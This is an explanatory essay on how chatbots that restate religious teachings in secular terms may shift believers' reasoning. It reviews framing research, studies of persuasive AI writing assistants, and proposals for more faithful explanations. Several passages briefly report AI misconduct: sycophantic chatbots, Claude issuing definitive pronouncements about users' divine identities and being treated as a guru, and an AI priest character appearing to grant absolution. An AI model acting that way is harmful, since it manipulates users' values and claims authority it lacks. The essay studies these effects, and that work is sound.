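### Reasons that work as a veto

A follower of Rabbi Auerbach would object to the whole calculation, because no number of lives saved would permit killing the donor. In a weighted sum, enough good can outweigh any harm. If saving a life counted +10 instead of +2, the woman's original weights would give +1.9, and she would sign even though she hadn't resolved her doubt.

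People sometimes treat a reason as a veto, and how they understand an issue can affect whether they do. In 1996 Dhavan Shah, David Domke and Daniel Wackman gave evangelical Christians and university students news stories about election candidates. Some stories presented health care as an ethical issue and others in material terms, such as its cost. People who understood the issue ethically were more likely to use it to rule candidates out, instead of balancing it against the candidates' other positions.

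In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges and colleagues described to Israeli settlers a peace deal in which Israel would give up land. Settlers who regarded the land as sacred reacted more angrily when the deal also included a large payment to Israel, and less angrily when the Palestinians would give up something sacred too. If people judged a deal by simply adding up its weighted costs and benefits, the payment should not have made it look worse.

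When one concern in an argument is a veto, restating the argument can do more than change its emphasis. In the rabbis' argument, the doubt about whether the donor is dead must be settled before the operation can be considered at all. A chatbot that lists this doubt alongside the number of lives saved and the family's feelings turns it into something to weigh against them. The woman might still rank the doubt first but misunderstand its role, and an experiment that asked her to rate the importance of each concern would record no change.

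### Arguing from the audience's values

In *moral reframing*, a speaker argues for a position from moral values that the audience already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this in 2013 by having Americans read messages about the environment. One message described the harm people were doing to nature, and another described how contaminated the air and water had become and stressed the need to purify them. After the message about purity, conservatives' attitudes to the environment were much closer to liberals'.

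In 2015 Feinberg and Willer applied the technique to other issues. Conservatives were more favourable to same-sex marriage, for example, after reading that gay couples were proud and patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about equality. The researchers also asked liberals and conservatives to write arguments that would persuade the other side. Both groups seemed to fall back on their favourite moral vocabulary, as language models do. Fewer than one in ten liberals appealed to more conservative values, and conservatives did no better at appealing to liberal ones.

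When a chatbot gives a Catholic woman secular reasons for her church's rule, it does the reverse of moral reframing, because it moves the argument away from her tradition's values. If Feinberg and Willer are right, she may find the rule less convincing. Even a sympathetic defence of this kind could leave her wondering why her church makes so much of a small risk.

The evidence for moral reframing is mixed. A 2016 study reported that American conservatives became more favourable to protecting the environment after reading appeals to patriotism, authority and purity. According to FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a page in an open-science organisation's atlas of replications, the one recorded attempt to repeat that study failed. In two new studies, Voit and colleagues (2026) found that appeals to conservative values did not bridge the divide between liberals and conservatives.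 They had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. This failure is a reason to distrust the larger effects, but it does not refute the whole technique, since other researchers have reported successes with other issues.

It is also unclear why reframing would work. The usual explanation is that conservatives care about purity and liberals don't. But conservatives tend to rate harm and fairness about as highly as loyalty, authority and purity on the moral foundations questionnaires, so an argument about harm should appeal to them as much as one about purity. Perhaps they had already heard and rejected the arguments about harm, or perhaps talk of purity made the writer sound like a fellow conservative. In either case, the effect would be weak evidence of how much weight the readers give to purity.

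### Religious reasons and religious people

Researchers have rarely given believers a religious and a secular reason for the same teaching and compared the results. They have more often studied which kinds of reason believers prefer. In 2012 the psychologist Jared Piazza asked people to compare moral arguments based on rules with ones based on consequences, and found that more religious people tended to prefer the arguments based on rules.

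In 2014, Piazza and Paulo Sousa found that religious people, like political conservatives, were less willing to say that acts such as lying or killing could be right if they did more good than harm. Religious participants also tended to condemn people who broke a taboo without harming anybody. The taboo cases in effect tested whether these participants would still condemn an act with the harm removed, and their judgments did not depend on the harm.

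A believer with this outlook might read an explanation based on harm and not treat it as decisive. But someone who refuses to break a rule for the sake of good consequences can still think that good consequences are why the rule exists. A Catholic might also prefer arguments from rules without knowing which argument her church gives for a particular rule. Her preference could keep her from accepting the conclusion a restatement suggests, but it would not supply the premise the restatement left out.

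In some experiments, researchers have varied the reasons that believers hear. Paul Djupe and Gregory Gwiasda reported in 2010 that evangelicals were more open to an evangelical leader's case for acting on climate change if they learned that he had reached his view in a way they respected, such as through prayer. Lewis, whose history of evangelical rights claims is discussed above, worked with Djupe and others on experiments that found that hearing religious conservatives argue from rights could make people more tolerant of groups they disliked. In both cases, the researchers measured changes in attitudes but not which religious questions participants thought were still open.

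Djupe and Gwiasda's result may depend on trust as much as on the argument. Druckman showed in 2001 that whether a frame works can depend on whether people think its source is credible. In a debate about aid to the poor, the same frame worked when it was attributed to the former general Colin Powell but not when it was attributed to the talk-show host Jerry Springer. *Who Said What?* tested whether it matters that the source shares the reader's identity. It found mixed results when people saw competing frames, but concluded that identity is important enough to study further.

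It is hard to predict from this how believers will treat a chatbot. A Muslim may trust it less than an imam because it has no faith, or more than a secular newspaper because the chatbot seems impartial. If its answer begins with "Islam teaches", she may treat Islam as the source and hardly think about the chatbot.

### Hearing the other side

Most classic framing experiments show each participant only one frame, although people usually hear several in real political arguments. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault showed some people both frames of an issue, such as free speech and the risk of violence at an extremist group's rally. People who read only one frame tended to follow it, while those who read both were more likely to take the side that matched their existing values.

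Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that competition between frames does not always cancel out their effects. In their experiments about an extremist rally and managing a city's growth, a frame's strength, meaning how persuasive people found it, mattered more than how often they saw it. If one side has a much better argument, presenting both sides will not prevent that argument from moving people, and perhaps it should not be expected to.

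*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, small effects when they competed, and negligible effects on behaviour. If secular restatements of religious arguments work the same way, a chatbot might change what a Catholic says about IVF more easily than whether she books a clinic appointment.

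Moral judgments can also respond to wording when the facts stay the same. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described outcomes positively or negatively, for example as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call moderate. The analysis covered only published articles, and journals are less likely to publish experiments that find no effect. More importantly, the experiments used equivalence frames, which describe the same facts in different words, and secular restatements of religious arguments are rarely equivalent in this way.

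Strong commitments can change the direction of a framing effect. *Framing Effects* describes a survey experiment in which Swiss voters read frames and party cues during a heated referendum on immigration. They sided more firmly with the party they already supported, whichever side the frame favored. This shift was especially large among voters who knew little about politics and supported the party most associated with the issue.

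Believers might behave like those voters. A woman who is loyal to her church but knows little of its theology could read that premarital sex is wrong because it causes emotional harm, and become more certain that her church is right. Researchers who measured only her opinion would probably report that the restatement had strengthened her faith, even though it gave a different reason from her church's.

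A believer's surroundings also affect how many other framings she hears besides the AI's secular restatement. If she reads the catechism, listens to sermons and argues with her mother, she will hear the religious reason too. If she asks a chatbot because she is too embarrassed to ask anyone else, she may hear only one frame, which is closer to the conditions of the early experiments than to those of an election campaign.

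### Writing with a model that has a point of view

Research on AI text began with studies of people who write with a model's help. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested ways to continue their sentences and favoured one side. People with the assistant argued more for that side in their posts, and their answers to a survey afterwards shifted towards it.

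The posts alone do not show that anyone changed their mind, because writers may have accepted suggestions to save time. The survey is better evidence, but participants had just written in favor of one side and may have wanted their answers to match. They also took the survey immediately after writing, so it does not show whether any change in opinion lasted.

In later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues tested the same kind of assistant on other public issues, including the death penalty. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice its bias. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect. The assistant also influenced people more than similar suggestions presented as ordinary text.

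That last result may matter for religious use. A teacher who works a chatbot's suggestions for a Sunday school lesson into her own sentences may be more affected than someone who only reads its answer. But the comparison covered only which side people took on public issues, not the reasons they gave for a belief they already held.

In a study closer to the subject of cultural loss, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about topics such as their favourite food and festival, with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans', and the assistant tended to propose pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival. An Indian who wants to write about Diwali can easily ignore the suggestion of Christmas, but she is less likely to notice if the model helps her describe Diwali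 mainly as a time for family and sweets.

Agarwal and colleagues measured what people wrote, not what they believed. A Hindu might write a bland paragraph about Diwali with an AI assistant and still worship Lakshmi as before. But if she used the assistant to explain the festival to her children, they would get only the bland version.

Moral advice can influence people who only read it. In a 2023 study by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, 767 Americans read ChatGPT's advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions, and readers tended to follow whichever answer they saw. Most of them thought they would have made the same judgment without it. A believer could be similarly wrong about whether an explanation had affected her, so asking her would not be enough to find out.

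### Discussing twenty dilemmas with a chatbot

The most detailed evidence about moral conversations comes from Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from *deontology*, the view that some rules bind us whatever the results, and the other from *utilitarianism*, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots and then judged each one themselves.

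The researchers wanted to measure deontological and utilitarian outlooks separately. A person who refuses to kill one man to save five might be following a rule, or might doubt that killing him would help. Half of the dilemmas therefore involved a harmful act that would do more good than harm, and the other half involved a similar act that would not. A strict deontologist rejects the act in both kinds of dilemma, while a utilitarian rejects it only in the second.

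The standard calculation for this method uses p, the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the act would do more good than harm, and q, the share they reject when it would not. The person's utilitarian score is U = q − p, and their deontological score is D = p ÷ (1 − U). Someone who rejects 6 of the 10 acts that would do more good than harm and 9 of the 10 that would not has U = 0.3 and D = 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. D cannot be calculated for a perfectly consistent utilitarian, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five such people across their two studies.

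In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone, discussed them a week later with either a deontological or a utilitarian chatbot, and answered them alone again two weeks after that. They exchanged about two or three messages on each dilemma. Immediately after the discussions, the deontological chatbot's group scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on deontology than the utilitarian chatbot's group, which scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on utilitarianism. Both effects are large by the usual standards in psychology.

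Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe this as slight decay and infer that people had deeply internalised the principles. The decay seems more than slight for deontology, since the gap between the groups had shrunk by about two-fifths. Still, the effects were present after two weeks, while many framing experiments follow people for only a few minutes.

The inference about internalisation is also open to question because people answered the same 20 dilemmas each time. Someone who had agreed with a chatbot about a dilemma might remember that conversation, or their own answer, two weeks later. New dilemmas at the end would have better tested whether people had learned a principle. Of the 160 people who started the study, 34 did not complete all three stages, and they may have found the conversations less convincing.

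### When people care about outcomes but disagree about them

The second study tested whether the effects extended beyond the dilemmas. About a third of its 274 participants, all in the United States, answered without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who used the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 and left deontological scores about the same.

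Everyone then rated 11 policies that a local government might introduce and that neither chatbot had discussed, including abortion freedom, euthanasia and compulsory organ donation. Higher deontological scores among people who had used the deontological chatbot were associated with lower support. This accounted for drops of 0.52 points on the rating scale for abortion freedom, 0.43 for compulsory organ donation and 0.22 for euthanasia.

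These figures estimate how much the chatbot changed people's views through their deontological scores. Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, but not the scores, so something else might explain the link between scores and views. For example, a cautious person might both reject harmful acts in dilemmas and dislike new policies. The deontological chatbot also seemed to make people warier of almost everything, including mandatory vaccination and the death penalty. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people who worried about breaking moral rules would prefer not to approve anything new. If so, the result may reflect caution as much as any particular moral rule.

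The utilitarian chatbot raised people's utilitarian scores but had no significant effect on their support for any of the policies. A likely reason is that people who agree that results matter can disagree about what the results will be, so the chatbot could change how people reason without changing their average opinion. For example, one participant might expect legal euthanasia to prevent suffering, while another might expect it to put pressure on old people.

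The same could happen with religious arguments. Two members of a synagogue might learn from a chatbot to think about organ donation in terms of saving lives and individual choice. One might then support it because it saves lives, and the other oppose it because she fears hospitals will pressure families. Opinion in the synagogue would look unchanged, though neither was still asking what the Talmud counts as death.

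This study also does not show that chatbots make people more secular. Its chatbots taught rules and consequences, which can both appear in religious arguments. The deontological chatbot moved people towards the kind of reasoning religious participants preferred in Piazza's studies. Lyu and colleagues did not examine whether religious people responded differently.

### What people think of next

Almost all of these researchers measured opinions, which are the easiest of the three outcomes to measure. They mainly studied students, American adults and voters, although a few studied evangelicals or settlers. There is less evidence about weights. Nelson and colleagues asked students about the importance of public order, which is close to the weight in the sum. Lyu and colleagues' scores are a rougher measure, because they estimate a person's general tendency towards rules or results, not how much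 she cares about any one reason.

The studies that come closest to measuring which questions people ask mainly use news stories. In 1997 Vincent Price, David Tewksbury and Elizabeth Powers had students read a story about possible cuts to their university's funding and then write down their thoughts. Different versions emphasised a conflict, a personal story or the consequences of the cuts. The students' thoughts reflected the version they had read, and one kind of thought tended to displace others.

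This is better evidence than an opinion poll that a frame can stop people from considering some questions. It still doesn't establish this, because people leave many thoughts off a list without considering them settled or unimportant. A student who wrote only about tuition fees might have readily said, if asked, that she also wanted to know which teachers would lose their jobs. The students also couldn't look up the university's decision in scripture or take it to a religious authority.

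In Paul Brewer's 2002 experiment on gay rights, some participants read an argument about equality and others read one about traditional morality, and then they explained their own views. They tended to use the language they had read, but some used it to reject the argument's conclusion. Similarly, a Catholic who reads that her church forbids IVF to protect embryos may answer, "But what if the clinic protects them all?" She disagrees with the restatement, but her objection is still about protecting embryos because that was the reason she read.

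Another Catholic might read the same restatement and reply that embryos are not the church's only concern. She would have noticed the missing premise, and her list of questions might not change. Both women could give the same answer in a survey about whether IVF is wrong, so researchers would need to record the questions each woman asked.

Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023) had worshippers at a Taoist temple hear a sermon from either a robot or a human preacher. Worshippers found the robot less credible than the human, and hearing it left them less committed to their religion. The experiment varied the preacher but not the arguments in the sermon. No known experiment has given adherents an AI restatement of their own tradition's argument and recorded what they asked next.

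## Use by religious communities and ways of restating more faithfully

Believers already use chatbots to learn about their own religions. Shaza Nasheha, a 37-year-old Muslim from Singapore, often asks ChatGPT to explain Islamic concepts, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Nica, a 28-year-old Anglican from the Philippines, studies scripture with ChatGPT almost daily, although her pastor wants her to stop, according to The Japan Times. She calls it "an added layer" because she also has a Christian community and spiritual mentors. If ChatGPT gave her a secular reason for a Christian teaching, someone around her might notice.

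It is hard to say how common this is. About 5% of the queries in a public collection of millions of chatbot conversations were religious, according to an estimate from the consortium behind the AllFaith benchmark, reported by Mint. That figure does not show how many people wanted a teaching explained. The Journal reports that Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, told reporters it is unclear how much people use specifically religious AI tools.

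### A study of 1.5 million conversations

The best evidence from actual use concerns personal and moral advice in general. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could distort a user's value judgments, actions or beliefs about reality. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

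To protect users' privacy, the researchers had models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out the less relevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, and wrote summaries that the researchers could group by theme.

A conversation got the lowest rating for value judgments if Claude helped the user clarify her own values or offered several perspectives. It got the highest if she systematically handed her moral judgment over to Claude, for example by saying that she trusted only its ethical guidance. This distinction is useful for religious conversations because a believer may want help putting her convictions into words without wanting a chatbot to replace them.

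Only about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs about reality. Severe potential to distort value judgments was rarer, but still occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers gave no separate rate for religious conversations.

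These are rates of potential distortion, and the researchers found no case in this sample where a user's value judgments had demonstrably changed against her own values. But they could detect such a change only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, typically by expressing regret. A Catholic who comes away thinking that her church's rule about sex exists to prevent harm would have no reason to express regret yet, and the study would not capture a new doubt she raised with her priest a month later.

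The researchers also compared Opus's ratings with people's, and over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn that the classifiers make mistakes, that the summaries were not always faithful to the conversations, and that other companies' chatbots may behave differently.

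### Whose values count as the user's own

Sharma and colleagues treat values "as something that each person must discover for themselves". An observant Jew might say instead that God gave her people the commandments and that she has to learn them. The researchers' framework partly accommodates her view, because they don't regard deference as harmful in itself and they mention adults who voluntarily give authority over themselves to others.

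The examples they gave Opus are less accommodating. In one, a user wonders whether to leave a partner because they have different hobbies. The sample reply says the decision is the user's alone, and that "what matters is whether this incompatibility affects your overall happiness and connection". The instructions rate this reply as having no potential for distortion. That seems fair for a difference in hobbies, but the reply still makes happiness and connection the standard for the decision. The same reply to a Catholic wife thinking of leaving her husband would not address her marriage vows.

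The instructions also give "Your purpose is divinely ordained" as an example of a distorted value judgment, although a pastor might say this in an ordinary sermon. They group religious guidance with astrology and tarot, and allow that people can use all of these for reflection, but warn against treating them as factual authorities that override evidence about, say, medication. The warning is sensible, but followers of Rabbi Auerbach, who held that death comes only when the heart stops, treat Jewish law as an authority on whether a patient has died, not only as an aid to reflection.

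A chatbot that explained a church's rule by its effects on welfare could easily pass this test, because it would not have told the user what to value and might have asked what mattered to her. Opus would notice the problem only if it knew the church's own reason and looked for it.

Users may not complain either. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than average. A believer might similarly approve of an answer that makes her church's rule sound reasonable in terms she already accepts. If so, a company that trained its models on such ratings would reward the substitution, though Sharma and colleagues did not test this.

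In one group of severe cases, Claude made definitive pronouncements about users' divine identities, past lives and cosmic missions, and some users called it their guru. These conversations contained plenty of spiritual vocabulary, but the users were relying on Claude's authority. So more religious language from a chatbot would not be enough to keep a believer in touch with her tradition's reasons.

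### Testimony from builders and scholars

People who build or study religious technology have described changes that a week of anonymous conversations could not show. Waleed Kadous, who developed Ansari, a chatbot for Muslims, told Mint that models are often "sycophantic and focus on the user, not their community". He worries that believers may drift towards "more individualised" practice. Kadous has an interest in saying this because he offers an alternative, but his explanation is plausible. A Muslim who asks at her mosque about a savings account may learn which scholars her neighbours follow and why they disagree with her. A sycophantic chatbot is less likely to mention any of this.

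For *Is AI really neutral about religion?*, Brown (2026) interviewed Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion at Dalhousie University, about who has religious authority. Helland said that many believers once relied on religious specialists, and that the internet later let them search and compare for themselves. With chatbots, he thinks, they are delegating some of that work again. He also thinks chatbots gain influence through repeated use, and says that trust can strengthen this influence even if a chatbot never claims religious authority. If he is right, a believer may also take follow-up questions to the chatbot instead of to a rabbi who could have supplied a missing premise.

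In The Korea Times' *Tech companies turn to religion to make AI moral*, the anthropologist Webb Keane objects to the conventional view of religion "as a rule book", an assumption behind many requests for religious guidance. He traces this view to the scriptural religions, especially the Abrahamic ones. Extracting moral principles from every religion therefore favours some traditions and distorts others. A Hindu family may light lamps at Diwali without any principle in mind, but a chatbot asked for the festival's moral will probably supply one.

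Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who studies Catholic social thought and sits on Meta's Oversight Board, also worries that AI often "throws it all together, mixes it all up" when it draws on different traditions. He accepts that a living tradition can learn from others, but thinks it does so organically. The Catholic bishops who adopted the language of rights argued over several drafts and rejected one justification. A chatbot can combine the same vocabularies in seconds, without bishops reviewing the result.

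Kadous, Helland, Keane and Carozza are all well placed to notice changes in believers' questions, but they offer testimony rather than measurements.

### Anthropic's meetings and what guidelines say

AI companies have begun to ask religious people for advice. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the talks will inform the values it trains into Claude and the behaviour it chooses to test. Cosmos Institute counts more than a dozen such meetings, including one with about fifteen Christian leaders. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame who attended, told The Korea Times that she was impressed by how rigorously the company engaged with religion.

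The meetings have mostly concerned Claude's character rather than how Claude explains other people's beliefs. After a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, for instance, Anthropic gave Claude a tool for reminding itself of its ethical commitments during a task. The company reports markedly lower rates of misbehaviour on several internal tests, though it does not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Brian Green, another participant, told Scientific American that Anthropic is "looking for what works". A religious practice might well improve a model's behaviour even if the company ignored believers' reasons for it.

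One participant, writing for Religion News Service (2026), recalled that Bahá'í, Confucian, Christian and Sikh traditions all held that people need community and suffer without it. The group discussed how these traditions could help train Claude to reduce loneliness. The agreement may be genuine, but a Christian might explain it by saying that God made people for communion with him and with each other, which a Confucian would not. If Claude were trained only on the shared conclusion, it would learn a secular argument about loneliness that is attributed to several religions without their religious reasons for it.

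Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". It is unclear what that could mean for some religious disputes. For example, rabbis disagree about whether a brain-dead patient is alive, and averaging their positions would not help the patient's family.

Companies also publish guidelines for their models. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* notes that two of these, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, hardly mention religion. Kadous makes the same complaint and thinks secular humanism has influenced the companies far more than religion has.

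However, a document can cover religion without naming it often. Anthropic says one principle in *Claude's constitution*, written mainly by Amanda Askell, is that Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it wants people from many ethical traditions to recognise Claude's conduct as sensible and culturally aware. But a Catholic could find Claude sensible and still get an incomplete account of her church's argument about IVF.

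The wording of such documents can matter in practice. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training material. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and engineer, has written a close reading of the constitution that draws on Jewish thought and recommends specific revisions.

A useful guideline would have to specify what a model should do when someone asks it to explain a teaching. Several procedures might keep the tradition's own questions in the explanation, though no known study has tested any of them on religious arguments.

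### Starting with the tradition's own terms

A chatbot could begin with the reason the tradition gives, explain any unfamiliar words, and only then mention the benefits of the teaching, labelled as benefits. It would finish by saying whether the ruling would stand without them. An answer to the young Catholic woman who asked about sex before marriage might read:

> The Catholic Church teaches that sex belongs to marriage, in which a man and a woman give themselves to each other for life and remain open to having children. In this view, sex expresses a promise that an unmarried couple haven't made. Waiting may also spare people some heartbreak, but the church would object to sex outside marriage even if nobody got hurt.

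This is hardly longer than the answers chatbots usually give, and her boyfriend could follow it even if he had never been to church. She might still object to it, but her objection would probably be about marriage, for example whether a couple who have privately promised to stay together for life are already married. The church generally recognised such marriages as valid, though it disapproved of them, until the Council of Trent required a priest and witnesses in 1563.

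The simple version is also a restatement, and "promise" is a weaker word than the church would choose. Hurried readers may remember only that sentence. The experiments in which people read two competing frames are only partly reassuring, because participants tended to rely on values they already held. A woman asking what her church teaches may have no settled view to rely on. A simple experiment could test whether the order matters by giving some Catholics the church's reason first and others the benefits first, then recording what they ask.

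The opening words, "The Catholic Church teaches", also work because Catholicism has an official teaching office that can speak for the tradition. An answer that began "Islam teaches" and described only one view of bank deposits would leave out the Muslims who hold the other. The chatbot would instead have to describe the disagreement before explaining either side, which would make the answer longer.

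### Listing the premises that disappeared

A reader can compare a restatement with the original argument by going through the original step by step. The comparison below uses the restatement that Islam forbids interest because it exploits people in need, and returns to the earlier example of a woman buying a scooter.

| Step | In the restatement? | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| God permitted trade and forbade ribā | Only the ban | Is this a sale or a loan? |
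| Any increase stipulated on a loan is ribā | No | Did the lender stipulate an increase? |
| Profit belongs to whoever bears the liability for loss | No | Did the bank ever own the scooter? |
| Interest exploits people in need | Added | Is the charge fair? |

The last column matters most to a believer because it lists the questions she would no longer think to ask. It also helps outsiders, who can read the plain version first and then see why a jurist would consider it incomplete.

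The comparison has to start from the original text, because every sentence of an incomplete restatement may be true, as in the IVF example. Asking a chatbot what it left out may not be enough, since whatever led it to omit a premise could lead it to do so again. A different model might do better, but models make mistakes even in identifying which values a text expresses, and finding a missing premise is probably harder.

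Drawing up the list also means taking a position on what the argument is. Muslims who follow Muhammad Abduh would object to the word "Added" in the table, so a fair version would need a column for each school of thought, and after three or four columns few people would read it. Keane's complaint also applies here, because numbered premises suit a Vatican instruction much better than a festival or a pilgrimage. A tradition that teaches mainly through practice could end up with a list that none of its members recognise.

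### Asking adherents to translate it back

Researchers who translate questionnaires often ask a second translator to turn the result back into the original language, so that they can compare the two versions. The same could be done with a religious argument:

1. A model restates the argument in secular terms.
2. Adherents who have not seen the original read the restatement and write down, in their own religious language, what they think the argument is.
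3. Other adherents compare these versions with the original and note which premises have changed.
4. Everyone applies the version they read to a new case.

Adherents who know the tradition well may accidentally hide what a restatement left out. Suppose a rabbi reads that Judaism values saving lives and respects each person's right to decide about organ donation. In his own version, he will probably add from memory the dispute over whether death is defined by the end of breathing or of the heartbeat, so his version may look faithful even though the restatement wasn't. A Jew who knows less about the subject might write only that donation depends on consent. A good test would include both, because the difference between their versions would show how much the restatement relied on knowledge that many readers lack.

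As another check, participants in step 4 could consider a brain-dead man whose heart was still beating and who had signed a donor card. If readers of the original asked whether he was dead, and readers of the restatement asked only whether his signature was valid, the restatement would have changed the question.

This takes too long for a live conversation, but companies could use it to test a new model on a few hundred common questions. Some of the organisation it requires already exists. The universities behind AllFaith contribute expertise on particular faiths, and the researchers suggest developing scoring rules for individual traditions. Anthropic could ask some of the people it already consults to take part, which would give them a more specific task than discussing good character.

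The result would depend on who took part. If a company recruited only through official bodies, Catholics who reject the Church's ban on IVF for married couples and Orthodox Jews who want women to read from the Torah would have no say in whether the restatement was fair. If it also recruited dissenters, some restatements would never win everyone's approval, but the company could report who objected and why instead of averaging the scores.

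### Asking which explanation the user wants

The AllFaith researchers suggest that when a question about grief or marriage doesn't mention religion, a chatbot could ask whether the user would like guidance from a religious perspective, or could mention prayer, scripture or clergy as one possible source of help. Someone who asks why her church forbids IVF has already brought up religion, so the chatbot would need to ask her something else.

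An AI could ask, "Do you want the reasons your church gives, or reasons that people outside it could accept?" This is clearer than "Would you like a religious or a secular answer?", which suggests that the two answers have the same content in different words. A woman who has to explain her decision to an atheist sister may sensibly choose reasons that outsiders could accept, and she would know that they were not her church's argument.

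Some indirect evidence suggests that asking would work, since GPT-5.4 discussed theology with the Protestant user in the conversion study. But a model could offer to give the church's reasons and then give the model's usual reasons in more religious language. Only a check against the church's own texts would reveal this.

The question is little burden for an outsider, who can ask for the plain version, but a believer has to tell a company her religion, which is risky in some countries. She could also keep asking for other reasons until she found some she liked, which is close to the individualised practice Kadous fears.

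Audrey Tang, a former Taiwanese government minister, told Mint that people should be able to "customise the models they already use", partly to prevent a "flattening" of beliefs. A saved preference would spare users from answering the same question every day. But a Catholic who asked for official teaching a year ago might forget the setting and never learn from the chatbot that many Catholics disagree about IVF.

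### Chatbots that use a tradition's own sources

Some developers have built chatbots that draw on a particular religion's texts. Magisterium AI, from the Catholic startup Longbeard, uses a curated library of Catholic doctrine and scholarship, which the company expands by using robots to scan old books and manuscripts in Rome. Longbeard's head, Matthew Harvey Sanders, told Mint that the chatbot has millions of users in 190 countries. If he is right, there is demand for Catholic answers, but the user figures don't show whether those answers keep the church's reasoning intact.

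Raza Merchant, who founded hyder.ai for Shia Muslims, told Brown that general chatbots lacked "the religious context needed to answer a Shia Muslim accurately" more than they lacked information about Islam. This fits the evidence that models contain a good deal of theological information but often don't use it.

A chatbot that cites its sources lets users check them. America Magazine reports that a project at the University of Texas trained a system on more than 1,000 hours of talks by Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York, and invited him to test it. When the system attributed a statement to him, it could direct him to the moment in the video where he had said it. He found this "very difficult to dispute". This evidence is small, coming from one teacher about two years ago, but few explanations of a religious teaching have been checked by the teacher.

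Accurate citations do not prevent omissions. A Catholic chatbot could quote, word for word, the passage on destroying embryos from the Vatican's instruction on IVF, but omit the passage that condemns IVF even when no embryo dies. A user who followed the link would see that the quotation was genuine and might read no further. Combining citations with a list of premises would help, since the user could see from the list what else to look for.

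Religious language and a religious sponsor don't guarantee faithfulness either. In 2024 the website Catholic Answers introduced Father Justin, an AI character that looked and spoke like a priest. In at least one conversation it answered a confession with what sounded like absolution, which in Catholic teaching only a priest can give. A secular chatbot that advised the user to see a priest would have been closer to that teaching. Catholic Answers dropped the title "Father" after criticism.

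Someone also has to choose which texts a model draws on. Helland asks whether a group that trains a model to represent a religion thereby shapes how users interpret that religion. Shaykh AI avoids part of the problem by telling users that it draws only on the approved teachings of one Sufi teacher in Vancouver and is not a spiritual authority. Fanar, a family of Arabic-first models supported by Qatar, is meant to reflect Islamic values in general, so its developers have to decide which interpretations of Islam to include. The company Gloo sells controls that keep chatbots "theologically aligned". If those controls blocked a minority view, users would not see that the question is disputed, just as they might not after reading a secular restatement.

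Hyder.ai tries to be open about disagreement. Merchant says it separates established sources from matters on which scholars legitimately differ, and identifies whose position it is giving. No published test has checked how well it does this, and someone still has to decide which disagreements are legitimate. Outsiders, such as a Shia Muslim's non-Muslim husband, may also find the answers hard to use because they are unlikely to recognise the scholars' names. The names may be the most useful part for his wife, since many Shia Muslims follow the rulings of one senior jurist. Once she knows that two jurists disagree, she can ask which one she follows.
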